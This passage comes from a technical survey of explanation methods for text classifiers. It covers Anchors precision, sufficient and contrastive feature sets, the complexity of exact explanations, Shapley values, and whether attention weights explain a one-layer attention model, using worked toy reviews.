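| −2.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | superb, good, good |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | superb, good |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.97 | superb |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.99 | superb or any one "good" |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.996 | any single token |

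In the first three rows, tokens enter in the predicted order. With an intercept of 0.5, "superb" and the three "good" tokens each have precision 1. The exhaustive version chooses among these four at random, so it returns "good" three times out of four, although "superb" has twice the effect. In the last row it can return "slow", which counts against the prediction. The normal approximation misses these ties because it gives stronger tokens slightly higher values, all below 1, even when the true precisions are all exactly 1.

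Anchors become long close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts a person's income with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor lists nine of the person's twelve attributes. Such an anchor is correct but applies to very few other people.

Lopardo and colleagues tested the predicted order on logistic models with accuracies between 85% and 88%. They ran the software ten times on each document that the model classified as positive, and compared the anchor with the same number of words with the highest λ_j v_j. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity.

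| Documents | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

They say that these results confirm the prediction. That seems too strong for the first row, because two sets of equal size with a similarity of 1/3 share only half of their words. Agreement on the less confident predictions is good for restaurant and Yelp reviews and moderate for IMDB film reviews.

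Their explanation for the rise, which Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) repeat in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, is that many short sets pass the threshold when the model is confident, and the software returns one of them more or less at random. When the model is less certain, fewer sets pass, so the choice is more constrained. The missing third step is probably not the only reason the software's anchors differ from the predicted words, because the table of intercepts shows that the exhaustive version must also choose at random when precisions are equal. For logistic regression on Yelp, the exhaustive version's anchors had a similarity of 0.71 with the software's, compared with 0.35 between the software's anchors and the predicted words. The two experiments may have used different documents, but the gap in similarity suggests that ties in precision cause part of the disagreement.

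Another experiment avoids most of this difficulty. Lopardo and colleagues took four documents, with a logistic model for each, and gradually lowered the intercept so that the positive prediction became harder to maintain. They ran the Anchors software 100 times at each setting and repeated the procedure with perceptrons, which are also linear classifiers. As the anchors grew, words were added in order of λ_j v_j. Words with similar values, such as "great" (207) and "amazing" (192) in one perceptron, appeared about equally often.

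## Which exact explanations can be computed for interpretable classifiers?

LIME and Anchors estimate their explanations from randomly altered copies of a document. If the classifier's rule is known, one can instead compute an explanation from the rule, and the result is correct by definition. The main explanations of this kind are sufficient sets, contrastive sets and Shapley values. How hard they are to compute depends on the classifier, and they are hard to compute even for some classifiers that are easy to read.

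### Sufficient and contrastive sets

A set of tokens is sufficient if keeping those tokens guarantees the predicted class under every permitted change to the others. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any token from it makes it insufficient, and it has minimum size if no other sufficient set has fewer tokens. In the review (good, good, good, superb, slow), with deletion as the only permitted change, "superb" alone is a minimal sufficient set, and so is any pair of "good" tokens, but only "superb" has minimum size.

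A simple procedure finds a minimal sufficient set of tokens. It starts with the whole document and checks each token in turn, removing it if the remaining tokens are still sufficient. This takes one check per token, but the result depends on the order. Checking "superb" first leaves two "good" tokens, while checking it last leaves only "superb".

A set of tokens is contrastive if changing only those tokens can change the class. In the review, each minimal contrastive set consists of "superb" and two of the three "good" tokens. Deleting these three tokens lowers the score from 3.5 to −0.5.

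A sufficient set and a contrastive set always have a token in common. Otherwise one could change the class while leaving the sufficient set untouched, which contradicts its definition. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the stronger result that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a token with every minimal contrastive set, and that the same holds with the two kinds exchanged. This duality implies that a token belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. A token that belongs to no minimal set of either kind is called irrelevant. Under deletion, "slow" is irrelevant to the positive prediction in the review.

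### The greedy algorithm for linear classifiers

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, give a fast algorithm for finding a minimum-size sufficient set. For a positive prediction it works as follows:

1. For each token, calculate its possible loss, the most by which the score can fall if that token is free to change.
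2. Fix the token with the largest possible loss, then the next largest, and so on.
3. Stop when the possible losses of the tokens that are still free add up to less than the score.

The algorithm is optimal because every fixed token lengthens the explanation by one, so it is best to fix the tokens that remove the most risk. Sorting the tokens takes most of the running time.

The review has a score of 3.5. The table gives the possible losses both when free tokens can only be deleted and when each can also become a word worth −2.

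| Token | Loss under deletion | Loss under replacement |
|---|---|---|
| each "good" | 1 | 3 |
| superb | 2 | 4 |
| slow | 0 | 1 |
| **All five tokens** | **5** | **14** |

Under deletion, fixing "superb" reduces the total possible loss from 5 to 3, which is less than 3.5, so the algorithm stops after one token. Fixing two "good" tokens also reduces it to 3. Under replacement, fixing "superb" leaves a possible loss of 10, and then fixing the three "good" tokens one at a time reduces it to 7, 4 and 1, so the explanation needs four of the five tokens.

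A sufficient set therefore means little unless one states the permitted changes, which also affect what tokens are relevant. Under replacement, "superb", "slow" and two "good" tokens form another sufficient set of minimum size. Although "slow" counts against the positive class, keeping it helps to guarantee that class because the word that might replace it counts against the class even more.

The same algorithm works for naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply the overall probability of a class by the probability of each feature within that class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a two-class naive Bayes classifier is equivalent to a linear classifier. Earlier exact algorithms for naive Bayes took exponential time in the worst case.

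A document can have many minimal sufficient sets. For example, if 20 tokens each add 1 to the score and the intercept is −9.5, any ten of them form a minimal sufficient set under deletion, which gives 184,756 sets. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an algorithm that lists all such sets with only a short delay between them, but the complete list may be too long to use.

### How hard is each explanation to compute?

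An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any of those checkable problems. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

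The results also involve coNP-hard and Σ₂-hard problems. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem of confirming that no counterexample exists, where a computer could quickly check any proposed counterexample. Researchers believe Σ₂-hard problems would remain hard even for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing kinds of models by how hard it is to answer questions about their predictions. The table combines their results with later ones. The last column is about computing exact precision when the other features take random values.

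| Model | Check a sufficient set | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest contrastive set | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Additive, few values per feature | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Finite automaton | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
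| Random forest | hard | Σ₂-hard | NP-hard | hard |
| Neural network | coNP-hard | Σ₂-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |

The rows for linear models, trees and neural networks come from Barceló and colleagues. A random forest is many decision trees that vote on the class. *Unifying Formal Explanations* and Koriche and colleagues collect the hardness results for forests. The two entries marked only "hard" follow from those results, because if checking sufficiency or computing precision were easy, finding the smallest sets for forests would be easier than the results allow.

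These are worst-case results, and the #P-hardness for linear models arises only when the coefficients have many digits. Barceló and colleagues show that precision is easy to compute if the coefficients are small whole numbers. The algorithm adds the features one at a time and records how many selections give each possible total. In the five-token review, every total is a multiple of 0.5 between −1.5 and 4.5, so there are at most 13 totals to record. Coefficients with many digits can produce too many totals for this method to be practical. Even then, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to any desired relative accuracy. Barceló and colleagues show that this is impossible for neural networks under standard assumptions.

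### Why a readable tree can be hard to explain

Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a given prediction is NP-hard for decision trees. For linear models, a greedy algorithm finds a smallest set quickly.

Suppose a decision tree classifies a document as positive. The document differs from the path to each negative leaf on at least one test, since otherwise it would have ended there. A set of words is sufficient exactly when it includes, for each negative leaf, at least one word on which the document and the path differ, so that no permitted change can lead to that leaf. Checking a given set takes one pass through the leaves. Finding the smallest set means choosing the fewest words that block every negative leaf, a covering problem that is NP-hard in general. Barceló and colleagues had to show that the lists of differences can be complicated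 enough to make the problem NP-hard even when they come from a tree.

A contrastive set only has to lead to one negative leaf, so the smallest one comes from the negative leaf whose path differs from the document on the fewest tests. Finding that leaf again takes one pass.

The tree that tests for "food" and, if it is absent, for "about" and "everything" has two leaves with output 0. A review that contains all three words differs from the first leaf on "food" and "about", and from the second on "food" and "everything". Keeping "food" in the review rules out both leaves, and so does keeping "about" and "everything" together. These are the two minimal sufficient sets, and the set containing only "food" is the smaller.

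The hardness matters little for a small tree. A tree with 20 leaves of the opposite class has about a million possible combinations of blocked leaves, which a computer can check quickly. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) systematically studies which restrictions make such problems manageable, such as limits on the size of the explanation or the number of rules.

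Some explanations are harder to compute for a set of if-then rules than for a decision tree, even though each rule can be read separately. This is partly because it can be hard to decide whether a rule set gives every possible input the same class. Comparing the leaves is enough for a tree, but for a large set of rules that test for both present and absent words, one has to check whether the rules together cover every case, which is hard in general. An explainer has to solve this problem because the empty set of words is a sufficient explanation exactly when the class never changes.

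### Additive models

An additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results:

score = β_0 + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n).

An additive model is equivalent to a linear model when its features only record whether each word is present. With word counts as features, it can also represent nonlinear effects, such as the third "good" adding less to the score than the first.

The greedy algorithm still works if we can find the lowest value of each f_i over the permitted changes. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of computing an explanation depends on this step. We can try every value when each feature has only a few, but when the features are continuous and each f_i is a neural network, even checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-hard.

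Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, reduce the computation needed in this harder case. For each of the small networks, a verifier, which is a program that can prove bounds on a network's output, narrows down the lowest value only until it is clear how the features rank. A binary search then finds how many of the top features the explanation needs. With 1,000 features this takes about ten further checks, whereas dropping features one at a time takes 1,000 and guarantees only a minimal set. The guarantee covers changes within a chosen distance of the input. Random sampling can't safely replace the verifier because it can miss a narrow dip in one of the functions, and that dip may change the class.

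### Finite automata

Unlike linear models and trees based on TF-IDF, a finite automaton takes word order into account. It reads a text one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the text if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. Automata are used to search for patterns in text and to recognise malicious network traffic.

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) shows that following an automaton's steps can suggest the wrong explanation. The automaton in the first example accepts every five-letter word with "b" in third place, so the third letter alone is sufficient to explain why it accepts "bbbbb". However, the first two letters seem to be the reason, because the automaton reaches an accepting state after reading them.

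A second example accepts four patterns:

- "abc" followed by one or more "d"
- "ab", then any letter from "c" to "z", then one or more "e"
- "b", then one or more "c", then "da"
- "b" followed by one or more "c"

It rejects "accc". If each free letter may become any other single letter, there are two minimal sufficient sets. Keeping "a" and "c" in the first two positions guarantees rejection, because every accepted word that starts with "a" continues with "b". So does keeping the first and last letters, because accepted four-letter words that start with "a" end in "d" or "e". There are also two minimal contrastive sets. One is the first letter, since changing it can produce the accepted word "bccc". The other is the second and fourth letters, since changing both can produce "abcd", which is also accepted. As the duality requires, each contrastive set shares a position with both sufficient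 sets.

Here too, whether a set of letters is sufficient depends on which changes are permitted. The automaton also rejects "ceccd". If each free letter may only be replaced by another single letter, keeping the "e" in second position guarantees rejection. If a free letter may become a longer string, keeping the "e" is not enough, because the automaton accepts "abeeee". Keeping both the "e" and the "c" after it is one way to restore the guarantee, because no accepted word contains "ec".

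Cuartas Granada and colleagues find a minimal sufficient set by dropping letters one at a time and checking whether the automaton still accepts (or rejects) every permitted word. This takes on the order of |Σ| · m · n² steps for an automaton with m states, an alphabet of |Σ| symbols and a word of n letters. But if the input is a regular expression, a compact notation for the same patterns, and letters can become strings of any length, including none, the task is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. One reason is that the automaton can be exponentially larger than the expression.

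The table's entries for the smallest sufficient set and for precision follow from short arguments. Ordyniak and colleagues report that decision trees that test features in the same order on every path are as hard to explain as other trees. An automaton of similar size can compute the same function as such a tree by reading the features in that order, so finding the smallest sufficient set is also NP-hard for automata. Precision is easy to compute for random single-letter replacements, because one can update the probability of being in each state after each letter.

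In experiments, Cuartas Granada and colleagues listed every minimal sufficient and contrastive set for network traffic, DNA sequences, random automata and paths through mazes. The largest automaton, built from 98 signatures of network attacks, had 30,590 states. Runs that finished took about 20 seconds on average, but about 1,000 of the maze runs reached the ten-minute limit. The average input had 50 minimal sufficient sets of 11 symbols each, so even a correct explanation of this kind can be longer than a person would want to read.

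### Sets that suffice with high probability

A common way to shorten explanations is to accept a set of features with high precision, as Anchors does, but this can make explanations harder to find.

For a decision tree, dropping one word at a time quickly finds a minimal sufficient set. This procedure fails when the set must instead meet a precision threshold, because adding a token can lower precision. In the five-token review, the empty set has precision 0.84, but fixing "slow" lowers it to 0.75. Removing any single token from a set may therefore push it below the threshold even though a much smaller subset meets it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding even a minimal high-precision set is NP-hard for decision trees, although computing the precision of a given set is easy. Subercaseaux and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can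 come close to the smallest size in general.

Linear models have the opposite difficulty. Adding the tokens with the strongest support first gives the highest precision at every length, but computing that precision exactly is #P-hard. Sampling can reliably show whether a set passes unless the set's precision is extremely close to the threshold. For example, the empty set's precision for the review is exactly 27/32, so if the threshold were also 27/32, no number of samples could reliably show whether the empty set passes.

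Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the threshold at random from a small interval, δ − ε to δ + ε, where δ is the requested value. The random threshold is then unlikely to fall too close to the precision of any candidate. With probability at least 1 − γ, their algorithm returns a set that has minimum size for some threshold in the interval. Up to logarithmic factors, its running time grows as d/(ε²γ²), where d is the number of features. They describe linear models as the first model class with such a positive result. The user loses a little control over the threshold, which seems acceptable when the choice between 0.95 and 0.949 is arbitrary.

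Koriche and colleagues explain a prediction with weights instead of a set of features. Their explanation is a linear function with at most k non-zero weights that exactly reproduces the model's output at the input. In one of their examples, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation attributes −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 points to a short credit history. A set containing the two features could not show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

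The error they want to minimise is the average difference between the model's output at x and its output at other inputs to which the explanation gives the same value. For neural networks this is even harder than an NP-hard problem. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error on random samples. With enough samples, a bound like the earlier one for sets of words holds with high probability. The error they care about is then at most

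(1 + exp(−σ))^k · (v + ε),

where v is the smallest fidelity error on the samples, ε is a chosen tolerance, and a larger σ keeps the samples closer to the input. The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. One of their two algorithms finds the best explanation on the samples exactly but becomes slow on large problems. The other runs in polynomial time, with a weaker bound and a need for more samples as σ grows.

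The method needs only the model's outputs, so the bound holds for any model, but the bound can be very loose. For the rule that requires both "very" and "good", with σ = 0, the bound allows an error of 4 · 1/8 = 0.5, although the two words guarantee the prediction. In experiments, both algorithms had lower errors than LIME on the measure the method targets.

Another way to avoid the hardness is to explain the whole model with one set of features. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for the features that best predict the class on average over random inputs. Adding a feature can never lower this average. If the inputs are versions of the five-token review with tokens randomly deleted, fixing whether "slow" is present raises the average agreement from 0.736 to 0.754, although it lowers the precision for the full review. Their algorithm finds a nearly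 optimal set for any classifier, in manageable time when the set is small. However, such a set doesn't explain why a particular document received its class.

### Exact Shapley values

For the review scored by the linear classifier, each distinct word's Shapley value is its total contribution to the score, which is 3 for "good", 2 for "superb" and −1 for "slow".

Shapley values change if one explains the class instead of the score. If the output is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 otherwise, "good" and "superb" get 0.5 each and "slow" gets 0, since either positive word is enough and "slow" never reverses the result. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that the values can also be harder to compute for the class. For additive models whose features have few values, computing them takes polynomial time for the score but is #P-hard for the class. As with precision, the problem becomes easy if the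 coefficients are small whole numbers.

Decision trees are easy in both cases, because of the linearity axiom. A tree is a sum of rules, one for each leaf. Suppose a leaf has output 1 and requires p words to be present and q words to be absent. A required word changes the rule's output only if it arrives after the other p − 1 required words and before all q forbidden ones. In a random order this has probability (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!, which is the word's Shapley value for that leaf. A similar formula with a minus sign covers the forbidden words. Adding up the leaves gives exact values without listing any orders. (This treats an absent word as deleted. Another common definition averages the output over random values of the absent features.)

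### Can Shapley values credit irrelevant words?

Huang and Marques-Silva have argued that even exact Shapley values can be misleading. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes four possible faults. An irrelevant feature may get a non-zero value, or it may outrank a relevant one. A relevant feature may get a value of zero, and it may do so while an irrelevant one gets a non-zero value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of on/off features, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. It leaves open how common such functions are.

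Suppose a classifier calls a review negative if it contains "slow", unless it also contains both "not" and "bad", and calls all other reviews positive. The review "slow, not bad" is therefore positive. Under deletion, its only minimal sufficient set is {not, bad}, so "slow" is irrelevant. Yet "slow" has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at −0.67 for the positive class, compared with 0.33 each for "not" and "bad".

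One defence is that the minus sign already marks "slow" as evidence against the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this because an irrelevant feature plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. The claim about changing the prediction is too strong for this example. Deleting "not" makes the review negative only because "slow" is still there. Without "slow", the review would stay positive whatever one deleted. "Slow" is irrelevant only in the sense that no minimal change that flips the prediction involves it.

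A better defence is that, by the dummy axiom, any word with a non-zero value affects the output for some selection of the other words. The values for "slow, not bad" correctly reflect that "slow" lowers the output in four of the six orders in which one can add the words. They measure average influence, while sufficient sets identify what guarantees this prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva's results show that it is wrong to read one as the other. For example, it would be a mistake to take "slow" as the main reason for the positive prediction, or to delete it in the hope of changing the class.

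Like Shapley values, relevance depends on assumptions about missing words. "Slow" was irrelevant in the five-token review under deletion but relevant under replacement. If each absent word is treated as present half the time, the Shapley values for "slow, not bad" become −0.21 for "slow" and 0.29 for each of the others, so "slow" still gets credit but no longer ranks first.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues avoid the conflict with formal feature attribution, which scores a token by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. Irrelevant tokens therefore always get 0. For the rejected word "accc", the first letter gets 1, the second and fourth get 0.5, and the third gets 0. They call the measure unbiased, but it can score a token that guarantees the prediction by itself below tokens that don't. Under deletion, the minimal sufficient sets of the five-token review are "superb" alone and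 the three pairs of "good" tokens, so "superb" gets 0.25 and each "good" gets 0.5.

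## What do explainers return for a one-layer attention classifier?

A one-layer attention classifier scores a text by taking a weighted average over its tokens, with weights that the model computes from the text. In complexity, it falls between TF-IDF classifiers and the transformer, which stacks many such layers. Each word reduces the weight of the others, which does not happen in a linear model with plain TF-IDF.

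### How the classifier computes a score

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, study a classifier that works as follows:

1. It turns the token at position t into an embedding e_t, a list of 128 numbers in their experiments. The embedding is the sum of a learned list for the token and a fixed list for the position.
2. It multiplies e_t by learned matrices to get a key k_t = W_k e_t and a value v_t = W_v e_t. The key determines how much weight the token gets, and the value determines what it contributes.
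3. A special classification token, added to every text, supplies a query q. The match between query and key is s_t = q·k_t / √d_att, where d_att is the length of the key.
4. The softmax function turns the matches into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1: α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_r exp(s_r).
5. The output layer, a row of numbers W_ℓ, turns the weighted average of the values into a score.

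Steps 2 to 5 make up one head. The model has K heads, each with its own matrices, and averages their scores. It pads short texts with a placeholder to fill a fixed window of T_max = 256 positions, and the placeholder also receives attention.

Write u_t = W_ℓ v_t for the token's own score, the score the head would give if all attention went to that token. The output of head i and the final score are then

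f_i = Σ_t α_t u_t and f = (f_1 + … + f_K) / K.

The prediction is positive if f is above 0. A token's match and own score depend only on the token and its position, so "bad" has the same own score after "not" as after "very". One word affects another only by changing its share of the attention. In a deeper model, other words can also change the own score of "bad".

### Attention weights as explanations

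Since the model computes attention weights anyway, people often use them as the explanation, taking the average or the maximum over the heads. These weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. They also leave out the tokens' own scores.

Suppose a review consists of three words, with one head and no padding. "Film" has attention 0.5 and own score 1, "superb" has 0.25 and 4, and "slow" has 0.25 and −2. The score is 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1. Attention ranks "film" first, but if we delete it, the other two weights rise to 0.5 each and the score is still 1. Deleting "superb" lowers the score to 0, and deleting "slow" raises it to 2. In general, deleting token t from such a model lowers the score by

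α_t (u_t − f) / (1 − α_t).

A token with a large weight therefore has no effect if its own score equals the average.

Lopardo and colleagues give an example in which a sentiment model classifies the text "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Both attention summaries rank "popular" first, but LIME and four gradient methods do not. All the methods give "questionable" a large weight, but only LIME and gradient times input mark it as negative.

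### Gradient explanations

For text, gradient methods measure how the score responds to a tiny change in the embedding e_t. This gives 128 numbers per token, which the methods reduce to one by taking their mean, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) or their Euclidean length (the L2 norm). Gradient times input instead multiplies each number by the corresponding entry of e_t and adds up the products.

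Theorem 4.1 of Lopardo and colleagues gives the gradient exactly:

∇f(e_t) = (1/K) Σ_i [ α_t W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ + (α_t / √d_att) · W_ℓ(v_t − Σ_r α_r v_r) · W_kᵀ q ].

The weights, values, matrices and query inside the brackets belong to head i. The term α_t W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ comes from changing the token's value while the attention stays fixed. The rest comes from changing its key. Raising the match s_t by a small δ raises α_t by α_t(1 − α_t)δ and lowers every other weight α_r by α_t α_r δ. The head's output therefore changes by α_t(u_t − f_i)δ, where u_t − f_i = W_ℓ(v_t − Σ_r α_r v_r).

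The vector W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ is the same for every token. With one head, the gradient for a token whose own score is close to the average is therefore almost the attention weight times a constant vector. Lopardo and colleagues say that attention misses the influence of the output layer, but in this case that influence can only flip the sign of all the gradient means together. They also say that average attention correlates with the gradient's mean and L1 norm but not with its L2 norm, whereas here all three are proportional to attention. Several heads can break this pattern because each has its own vector.

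Gradient times input does use each token's own score. For one head without bias terms, the theorem gives

gradient × input = α_t u_t + α_t s_t (u_t − f).

The review "slow, superb" is an invented example, again without padding. Each embedding holds two numbers, the match, which is used for the key, and the own score, which is used for the value.

| Word | Match | Attention | Own score | Mean gradient | L1 norm | Gradient × input |
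|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1.10 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.19 | 1.88 | −1.99 |
| superb | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The score is −0.75 + 1.25 = 0.5, so the prediction is positive. Attention and the L1 norm both rank "slow" first and give it a positive value. Gradient times input gives it −1.99, and the negative sign is correct because removing "slow" would raise the score to 5.

However, the agreement with deletion is not reliable, because gradient times input can give opposite explanations for two classifiers with identical outputs. Suppose every embedding contains a third number, always 1, and the key subtracts twice that number. All matches fall by 2, the softmax cancels the shift, and the new classifier gives every text the same score as the old one. But gradient times input becomes 0.26 for "slow" and −1.00 for "superb", so both signs are wrong.

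### LIME

LIME uses only the classifiers' outputs, so it explains these two classifiers the same way. If it replaces deleted words with a placeholder whose original match and own score are both 0, the weights it fits without a penalty are −0.75 for "slow" and 2.5 for "superb".

For longer texts, Theorem 5.1 of Lopardo and colleagues approximates the limit of LIME's weight for word j:

β_j ≈ (3 / 2K) Σ_i Σ_t W_ℓ (α_t v_t − α_{h,t} v_{h,t}),

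where t runs over the positions that hold word j and every quantity belongs to head i. The subscript h stands for the placeholder: v_{h,t} is its value at position t, and α_{h,t} is the attention that position t would get if the whole window held placeholders. The theorem assumes an infinite bandwidth, a text of distinct words, and bounded values and matches. The text may grow with the window, but only as T_max^ε with ε below 1, so it fills a vanishing share of the window. (The printed error term has a positive exponent. The proof gives terms of order T_max^(ε−2) and T_max^(−3/2).)

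Like gradient times input, the formula contains α_t u_t, and it compares this with the same product for the placeholder. A word's weight is near zero if the placeholder would contribute as much in the same position.

The factor 3/2 appears to be a mistake. The proof treats every number of deletions as equally likely even after assuming that word j survives. But if word j survives, copies with few deletions are more likely, so another word survives with probability about 2/3 instead of 1/2. Correcting this makes the factor 1, which a simple case confirms. Suppose one word contributes α_t u_t, and the model treats all other words like placeholders whose own score is 0. The score is α_t u_t when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, so LIME's limit is exactly α_t u_t, while the theorem gives 1.5 times that.

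The formula also omits the competition for attention. If every token and the placeholder have own score 1, the score is always 1 and all LIME weights are 0. The theorem nevertheless gives a positive weight to any word that draws more attention than the placeholder. The proof neglects a word's effect on each other position, which is tiny, but there are T_max positions and the effects add up. Including them gives, for one head and a word at position t,

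β_j ≈ α_t (u_t − f) − α_{h,t} (u_{h,t} − f),

where u_{h,t} is the placeholder's own score. This changes one of the paper's conclusions. Lopardo and colleagues regard it as an advantage of LIME that a word's attention stops mattering when its own score is 0. In the corrected formula it still matters, and rightly so, because a neutral word with a large weight dilutes the effect of all the others.

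### How well the formulas fit

Theorem 4.1 is an exact identity, so it agrees with computed gradients. To test the formula for LIME, Lopardo and colleagues trained the classifier on IMDB film reviews and ran the default software five times on a negative review of 99 tokens and 71 distinct words. They report that LIME's weights matched the formula very well despite the repeated words. Over the whole test set of 25,000 reviews, the average Euclidean distance between LIME's weights and the formula was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. This is a typical error of about 0.08 per word for a review with 100 distinct words. It is hard to say whether that is small without knowing the typical size of the weights.

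A wrong factor can still fit well because real reviews fill much of the window. If the placeholder received no attention, all words received equal attention, and the words' own scores averaged 0, the factor would be about 1.8 at the default bandwidth. A trained model's factor is probably between 1 and 1.8, a range that includes 3/2.

Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that repeated words do no harm if no word occurs very often. They say the classifier differs from practical models mainly in lacking additional layers, non-linear steps and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Unlike this classifier, practical transformers also normalise their internal numbers.

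### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) require that attention correlate with other measures of importance and that different attention weights give different predictions. They tested mainly BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions, so the vector at each position carries information from the whole text. On IMDB, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for the BiLSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found the same contrast on medical records.

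The gradient formula explains much of this contrast. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when computing gradients and used the size of the gradient with respect to each word's input. For the one-layer classifier, that measure is |α_t u_t|, which includes the attention weight as a factor, so some correlation with attention is built in. In a BiLSTM, a word also affects the vectors at other positions, so its gradient is no longer proportional to its own attention weight.

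For the second requirement, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights and also searched for very different weights that left the output nearly unchanged, which they often found. This is expected in a one-layer model, because many different sets of weights can give the same score. In the review "film, superb, slow", the score stays at 1 for any weight on "film" from 0 to 1, as long as "superb" and "slow" share the rest equally.

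Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) make this objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*, noting that an average IMDB review has 179 attention weights but only one output. They accept the correlation results, but argue that weights changed by hand do not belong to any trained model. They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. The models succeeded, though their weights differed less from the originals than those found by Jain and Wallace's search.

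They also used attention weights as fixed weights in a simple model that processes each word without context. On IMDB, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the original weights contained some information about which words matter. On a news dataset, however, giving every word equal attention from the start barely reduced the original model's F1 score, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention cannot explain much there.

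The theorems show that attention weights are not contributions to the score, even in one layer, because the score also depends on the words' own scores. Since the theorems hold for any parameters, they don't show whether training gives large weights to words with large own scores. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) study this question in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, using a similar classifier whose embedding serves as both key and value. They show that after one training step, a token's own score shifts in proportion to how much more often it occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. They then assume that each training text contains exactly one token that reveals the label, and that all other tokens are equally common in both classes. If further training of the classification token settles on a direction, the revealing tokens get the highest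 attention in their texts, though irrelevant tokens may tie with them unless further conditions hold.

Real reviews contain many weak clues, so the assumption is strong, but Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a two-layer model trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews. Lopardo and colleagues cite contrary evidence from work on a formal language, where a layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while the model remained accurate.

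### Beyond one layer

Using one number per token causes some difficulties. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer, even with a skip connection and a non-linear step, cannot represent a sum of word weights, apart from trivial cases. For example, "superb" and "superb superb" get the same score because averaging identical values does not change them. They propose SLALOM, a surrogate that gives each token a value and an importance, which correspond to the own score and the match. Their proof assumes no padding, but in the classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, placeholders also receive attention, so repeating a word can raise the score. If all tokens and placeholders receive equal attention, that classifier is exactly additive.

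With several layers, one has to combine attention across them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attention rollout, which averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, representing the skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices (A + I)/2 over all layers. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that this linear approximation leaves out later non-linear processing, which gradients take into account.

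Other methods multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the score with respect to that weight. In one layer, this gives α_t u_t for each token, and these products sum to the score. Here, −0.75 for "slow" plus 1.25 for "superb" gives 0.5. Grad-SAM, described in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), first sets negative derivatives to 0, so "slow" would get 0. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) examines a method that multiplies such gradient-weighted maps across layers. It argues that gradient weighting turns the maps into contributions to the output, which can't be chained together like attention weights.

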